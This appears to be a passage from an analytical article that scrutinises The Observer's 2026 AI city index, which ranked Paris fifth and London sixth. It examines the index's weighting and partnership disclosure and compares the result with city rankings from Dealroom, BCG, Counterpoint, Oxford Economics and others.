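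Another of the Joint Research Centre's techniques bears on Atlantico's complaint about different matches. The auditors calculate separate weights for each economy, chosen to give it the best possible score, which they call the "benefit of the doubt". Paris and London would each put as much weight as the rules allowed on their own strongest areas. This is a fair way to find out how good each city looks at its best, but it is less useful to someone choosing between them, such as a founder deciding where to open an office, who needs to apply their own priorities to both cities.

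Neither of The Observer's press releases mentions a test of this kind or gives a range of ranks, but both link to a full methodology, which may include such a test. The team is familiar with these tests, since Mousavizadeh described testing the weights of the first Global AI Index.

If The Observer hasn't run such a test, it should, and it wouldn't need any new data. It could also have ranked Paris and London joint fifth, which is close to what Schuller said. But if cities within half a point of each other shared a rank, people would object to ranking cities separately over a gap of 0.51 points.

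The same caution will apply if London comes fifth and Paris sixth in 2027. Lagüera González and colleagues warn readers to consider the ranges before concluding that an economy has risen or fallen from one year to the next.

### The partner universities in Abu Dhabi

Little seems to be public about The Observer's partnership with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Khalifa University. Both are in Abu Dhabi, which came 11th in the index. "Partnership" could mean that the universities paid for the work, supplied data, lent researchers or just gave advice. Gulf News reported the partnership but not its terms, and The Observer's two press releases don't mention the universities. There is also no obvious public statement on editorial independence, such as a promise that the partners had no say over the results.

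The Observer says that its own AI Index team designed the index, devised its methodology and selected its indicators after consulting experts, including an advisory panel. It doesn't name the panel's members in the press releases, so they don't show whether anyone from the two universities sat on it.

There is no evidence that the partners influenced any city's score. Al Bayan reports that The Observer singles out one of them, Mohamed bin Zayed University, in its account of Abu Dhabi's strengths, but any description of AI in Abu Dhabi could reasonably mention the university. Still, The Observer should have named its partners in the press releases as well, because many readers will see nothing else about the index.

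Abu Dhabi scored low for infrastructure and for research, the sub-pillar where the universities' own papers would presumably count. These scores make crude favouritism less likely, but they don't rule out influence, since a city can do badly in some areas and still gain from how the weights were chosen.

The Observer labels Abu Dhabi, Paris and Seoul "state-built", meaning that their governments direct investment towards research, infrastructure, public adoption and the growth of private companies. Schuller credits Paris's state backing to a "top-down push", and Patricia Clarke, The Observer's technology editor, says that "sustained top-down investment" is building Seoul's AI economy. According to Al Bayan, The Observer describes Abu Dhabi in similar terms.

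The label groups Abu Dhabi with Seoul and Paris, which is flattering because both finished well above it. But the label describes only how the cities developed, and two of the three have no partner university.

It's hard to see how the partnership could have decided the order of Paris and London. Neither university has an obvious reason to care which of the two cities came fifth. A method that favoured Abu Dhabi wouldn't necessarily have favoured Paris. Abu Dhabi's highest score by far is for operating environment, and giving that more weight would probably have helped London. Giving public investment more weight would have helped Paris, but it would have helped Dubai more than Abu Dhabi.

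Most of these questions would be settled by knowing who paid for the eight months of work, who chose the weights, and whether the universities saw the results before publication.

### Another city study with the same partners

Oxford Insights (2026) worked with the same two universities on its own study of cities, which it published on 6 October, 12 days after Al Bayan first reported The Observer's ranking. The researchers studied Abu Dhabi in depth and also considered Seoul, London, Montreal, Helsinki and Tallinn.

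Oxford Insights is more open than The Observer about the connection. It names both universities in its press release, and the study's title, *City AI Readiness: A Deep Dive into Abu Dhabi and the Global Landscape*, shows the focus on Abu Dhabi. Readers can allow for that when they see Richard Stirling, the firm's chief executive, call Abu Dhabi "the right place to test" its framework, or read the claim that TAMM, the emirate's public services platform, resolves 96% of enquiries without human help. Oxford Insights gives no source for that figure in the release.

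The study doesn't put the six cities in order. It uses six pillars to describe them and sorts cities into four types:

- "Platform Cities", which build on infrastructure
- "Cognitive Cities", which build on research
- "Delivery Cities", which concentrate on services
- "Strategic Cities", which put AI at the centre of government and economic planning.

Oxford Insights classes both Abu Dhabi and Seoul as Strategic Cities, and The Observer similarly calls both state-built. The shared partners might contribute to this similarity, but the two governments' heavy involvement in AI is enough to explain it. Oxford Insights doesn't give London's type in the press release, and it didn't study Paris.

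Sorting cities by type avoids the problem that Atlantico identified, because a city that relies on state investment doesn't have to be ranked against one that relies on its companies. Oxford Insights concluded that there is no single model of AI readiness, but it wants to turn the framework into a City AI Readiness Index and plans a pilot with 15 to 20 cities. If that index produces a single total, Oxford Insights will have to choose weights too, and decide how to treat two cities that finish a fraction of a point apart.

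## How other rankings place Paris and London

Most other city rankings put London ahead of Paris. The main exception is the 2025 technology ranking by the data company Dealroom, which placed Paris fourth in the world and London sixth, according to Dell'Anna and Zaba's *Europe's top tech hubs*. Dealroom has since changed its method, and under the new one London was ahead in 2025 as well.

Each of these rankings measures something slightly different from The Observer's index. Dealroom's *The Global Tech Ecosystem Index 2026* (2026) covers technology companies of every kind, with a separate list for AI. BCG looks at how cities use technology to serve their residents. Counterpoint, a market research firm, counts AI projects in places such as hospitals and schools. *AI Cities Index 2026* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported Counterpoint's latest results on 1 December, and *Singapore Named World's Top AI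 City* (Counterpoint Research, 2025) covers the year before.

The Oliver Wyman Forum, run by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, ranked cities in 2019 by how ready they were for AI. The property company Colliers ranked them by their technology workers in 2025, according to City AM's *London claims number two spot in global ranking of AI hubs*. The American public relations agency 5W (2026) published a short list of AI hubs.

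| Publisher | Date | What it measures | Cities | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Observer | September 2026 | AI capacity | 57 | 5th | 6th |
| Oliver Wyman Forum | September 2019 | Readiness for AI | 105 | 5th | 2nd |
| Dealroom | May 2025 | Technology start-ups | 288 | 4th | 6th |
| Dealroom | May 2026 | Technology start-ups | 325 | 8th | 4th |
| Dealroom, AI list | May 2026 | AI start-ups | 325 | 7th | 5th |
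| Colliers | 2025 | AI and data science workers | Over 200 | Top ten | 2nd |
| Counterpoint Research | July 2025 | AI projects and the conditions for them | 100 | Below 8th | Below 8th |
| Counterpoint Research | 2026 | AI projects and the conditions for them | 100 | Below 10th | 6th |
| BCG | July 2026 | Technology in city life and services | 61 | 31st | 1st |
| 5W | July 2026 | Competitiveness as an AI hub | 25 | 7th to 14th | 2nd |
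| Oxford Economics | Not given | AI readiness within Europe | Not given | Near the top | Not given |

### Why Dealroom's order changed

Dealroom gives each city up to 500 points. In 2026 it gave up to 180 for venture capital, 120 for the combined value of the city's start-ups, 120 for the number of start-ups that had reached $1bn, 60 for founders from local universities and 20 for growth in funding.

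Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, Dealroom cut the weight of funding growth in this scheme and removed patents, which it plans to use in a separate ranking. Both changes probably hurt Paris. Dealroom's *Why does Paris rank above London?* (2025) attributed the earlier result to recent momentum, academia, and research and development. Momentum now makes up only 4% of the score.

Such measures could outweigh London's size, even though Dealroom accepted that London's technology sector was about twice as big as that of Paris, because Dealroom scores cities by percentile. A city's score depends on the share of other cities it beats, and the margin hardly matters. Beijing's start-ups are worth $1.7tn, nearly five times as much as Seoul's, but on that measure Beijing scores 118.9 out of 120 and Seoul 115.2.

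Large cities differ much more on growth. Between 2019–20 and 2024–25, funding grew by 165.6% in Austin and 1.1% in Los Angeles. This gave Austin a lead of 7.2 points out of 20 over Los Angeles on this measure. Beijing gained only a little more than half as many points over Seoul from being worth five times as much. In 2025, when growth had a larger weight, Paris was growing strongly while London's funding was flat or slightly falling.

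Percentiles squeeze the biggest cities together near the top, whereas plain min-max normalisation can squeeze most cities together near the bottom.

Dealroom also recalculated its 2025 ranking with the 2026 method to show which cities had really moved. By that method, London was already fourth in 2025 and Paris was seventh. The only real change for Paris was a drop of one place, because Austin passed it.

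Reuters reported that London had overtaken Paris thanks to more investment in AI and advanced technology. London did raise much more money in 2025, but it would have ranked ahead of Paris even without the increase. Tech.eu rightly warned that the two published rankings weren't comparable, but it gave the wrong reason when it wrote that the new one took in more factors, because Dealroom had actually removed a factor.

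Dealroom reduced the weight of growth because small cities could rise quickly in the ranking from a low base. Paris lost out from this change even though it isn't a small city. I don't think this makes either edition wrong. The 2025 ranking was a better guide to where a city was heading, while the 2026 one better reflects how much it has already built.

Dealroom's AI list is the closest of its rankings to The Observer's subject, and there London leads Paris by two places instead of four. But the list covers only companies, their investors and their founders, and leaves out government money, computing capacity and public services. It therefore overlaps mostly with the private investment and commercial ecosystem parts of The Observer's index. London easily won on commercial ecosystem and may have won on private investment, so the two publishers don't really disagree.

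Dealroom's boundaries are also generous to Paris. They include more than 200 towns within commuting distance, among them Saclay, whose university a tighter boundary would exclude. Dealroom also counts a company both where it was founded and where it is based now, so Paris gets credit for 11 companies worth $1bn or more that have moved away, mostly to the United States and Britain. Even with those, Paris has 53 such companies, compared with London's 137.

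### BCG and residents' experience of technology

BCG's ranking has the widest gap between the two cities. Awad and colleagues gave London 85 points, the highest score of the 61 cities, and Paris 68. Paris came 14th of the 20 European cities, behind Manchester and Helsinki.

The scores are closer together than the ranks suggest. Paris, in 31st place, was only ten points behind Berlin in sixth, and eight behind Beijing, Seoul and Singapore. But it was 12 points behind Dubai, in second place, and 17 behind London.

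BCG divides its 35 indicators among five domains:

- Outcomes (25%) covers quality of life, economic opportunities and the benefits residents get from technology.
- Adoption (25%) covers the use of generative AI, city apps and online government services, and how satisfied residents are with the apps.
- Enablers (25%) covers data, infrastructure, skills and funding for start-ups.
- Ways of working (15%) covers how the city government organises this work and its partnerships with companies.
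- Strategy (10%) covers the city's official plans.

Mistral would barely raise Paris's score on these measures. BCG's example of a start-up indicator is the number of funded start-ups in "city-related sectors", which would suit a company that manages traffic or waste better than one that trains language models. The €109bn of promised data centres would also do little to improve city services such as parking permit renewals.

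London reached the top ten in every domain except enablers, the one of the five most like The Observer's idea of AI capacity. Paris didn't reach the top ten in any of them. This fits The Observer's finding that London is better at implementation, but BCG ranked London first mostly for life and services in the city, so its ranking is weak evidence of how strong London's AI industry is.

Quality-of-life scores also depend heavily on who measures them. Awad and colleagues gave London the highest score for residents' outcomes, including quality of life. In Oxford Economics' 2025 Global Cities Index, a general ranking not focused on AI, London came 144th for quality of life and Paris seventh. City AM attributed London's poor result largely to the cost of housing.

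### Counterpoint and the number of AI projects

Counterpoint scored London 52.6 out of 100 in 2026, just ahead of Beijing on 51.4. Hong Kong, in tenth place, scored 43.1. Paris was outside the top ten, so it must have been at least 9.5 points behind London.

Counterpoint groups its measures under government and city initiatives, business and investment, and infrastructure and research. These seem similar to The Observer's pillars, so the difference in results is more surprising than it is for BCG. The most likely explanation is how Counterpoint measures activity. For the 2025 edition, it analysed more than 5,000 public and private initiatives, along with communications networks, universities and start-ups.

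ICTbusiness' *Top AI Cities Focus on Healthcare, Education, and City Management* reports that healthcare was the most common field for these initiatives, and that "smart" hospitals and clinics were the most common type of healthcare project. Counterpoint also found 290 projects in education, such as AI lessons in schools, and 238 in city management, such as traffic control and chatbots for residents.

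A count like this favours a city with many projects over one with a few huge ones. If Counterpoint gives each initiative similar weight, a hospital's new diagnostic tool could count as much as a multi-billion-euro data centre. Paris did well in The Observer's index because of large sums, many tied to a single company or summit. London's advantage is having far more companies, each of which can start a project or open a laboratory.

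Counterpoint's research director, Marc Einstein, offered a different explanation for Europe's weakness in 2025. He said Europe had only about half as much activity as North America because regulation was more difficult. That could help explain why London did better than Paris, since Britain is outside the European Union. But Madrid follows the same EU rules as Paris and came third in the world for AI projects in both healthcare and education.

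London rose from ninth or lower in Counterpoint's 2025 ranking to sixth a year later. The top eight in 2025 were Singapore, Seoul, Beijing, Dubai, San Francisco, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Abu Dhabi, according to The National (2025). Such a large change in one year is a reason for a little caution about Counterpoint's ranks, because projects are easy to announce and a busy year can move a city several places.

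### Rankings of readiness

Oxford Economics gives Paris its best result outside The Observer's index. Its AI Advantage Index compares European regions on current AI adoption, human capital, innovation and investment, infrastructure, and labour market structure. The firm names Stockholm, Paris and Helsinki among the top cities.

Oxford Economics' public summary doesn't mention London, so it isn't evidence that Paris beat London. London could be just below those three, or among them. The summary is undated, though the firm held a webinar on the same subject, *Europe's AI transition*, in June 2026.

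The labour market is the most distinctive part of this index. A city full of office workers may have more to gain from AI than one that depends on tourism, even if nobody there develops AI models. Stockholm and Helsinki are much smaller than Paris, so the index probably doesn't reward sheer size the way The Observer's appears to.

The Oliver Wyman Forum's older ranking also measured readiness, but included the ability to cope with the harm AI might do. It looked at four things:

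- whether a city understood the opportunities and risks and had a plan
- whether it could carry out that plan
- what it already had, such as universities and innovative companies
- whether it was improving.

London came second and Paris fifth. No city reached the top 20 in all four categories, according to a summary by the French energy company ENGIE. Many cities' main weakness was that they had not prepared for social effects such as unemployment.

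Some other cities' positions look strange next to The Observer's ranking. The Straits Times listed Seoul 16th and Beijing 18th, behind Dublin and Auckland. Seven years of rapid change in AI explain part of this, but a ranking of readiness can also favour a small, well-run city that produces little AI. The Forum keeps its weighting and normalisation methods private, so outsiders can't work out how much each factor mattered.

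### Two more rankings that favour London

Colliers compared cities on hiring for AI jobs, venture capital, universities and productivity. London's second place fits the earlier count of AI engineers, in which London led Europe and Paris came second. A company choosing where to open an AI office would find this ranking more useful than most of the others, because it is mainly about the people the company could hire.

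The 5W ranking deserves much less weight. One of its six equally weighted parts estimates how often chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude cite each city. This partly measures fame, which helps London. 5W also sells services that make clients more visible in chatbots' answers, so it has a commercial reason to treat that visibility as important. The ranking puts New York in its second tier, even though the city came second in both The Observer's index and Dealroom's.

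### Why Britain can rank above France when London ranks below Paris

The Observer ranks the United Kingdom above France, although it ranks Paris above London. In its 2025 Global AI Index of countries, the United Kingdom came fourth, South Korea fifth and France sixth, according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place* confirms the British result. The French result here comes from Comland, a Slovenian technology company, but Comland also reports that Germany came ninth, which matches the Czech site Lupa.cz.

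Britain can rank above France while Paris ranks above London, because a country's total includes everything outside its capital. Suppose Britain has 100 AI laboratories, 50 of them in London, and France has 90, 70 of them in Paris. Britain would then have 10 more laboratories than France, even though London had 20 fewer than Paris.

Dealroom found 23 British cities with enough successful or well-funded start-ups to include in its 2026 index, but only 11 French ones. Start-ups in Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh count towards Britain's total but not London's.

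Government money may matter too. If The Observer credited Paris with most of the French money but divided the British money among four cities, Paris would gain an advantage over London that France doesn't have over Britain.

The 2025 Global AI Index also still had a sub-pillar for talent, where Britain had beaten France the year before.

These differences didn't need to be large to reverse the order. In the 2024 edition, which Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* describes, the United Kingdom scored 30 and France 28. Britain ranked only 16th for development and 17th for infrastructure. Paris has some of its best assets in those areas, with Mistral's open models in development and French nuclear power in infrastructure.

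### Whether The Observer was the first to rank cities on AI

The Oliver Wyman Forum published its ranking of 105 cities in September 2019, seven years before Patricia Clarke wrongly claimed that nobody had mapped AI below the national level. Axios' *Cities aren't ready for the AI revolution* (2019) covered the ranking that month.

The Observer's claim is wrong even if the Forum's ranking is excluded, which would be fair because the Forum measured how ready cities were for AI rather than how much AI they had. Counterpoint's 2025 release, which describes a study of AI adoption in the world's 100 largest metropolitan areas, came out almost 14 months before The Observer's index. Dealroom's AI list and the 5W ranking, both published earlier in 2026, also predate the index, as does the British ranking by SAS.

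The press releases also include the more careful statement that "most analysis of global AI development takes a national lens", which is reasonable. The Observer may also have been the first to combine the performance of a city's AI models with public investment and adoption in one score. That claim would be much narrower, but it would describe what is unusual about the index.
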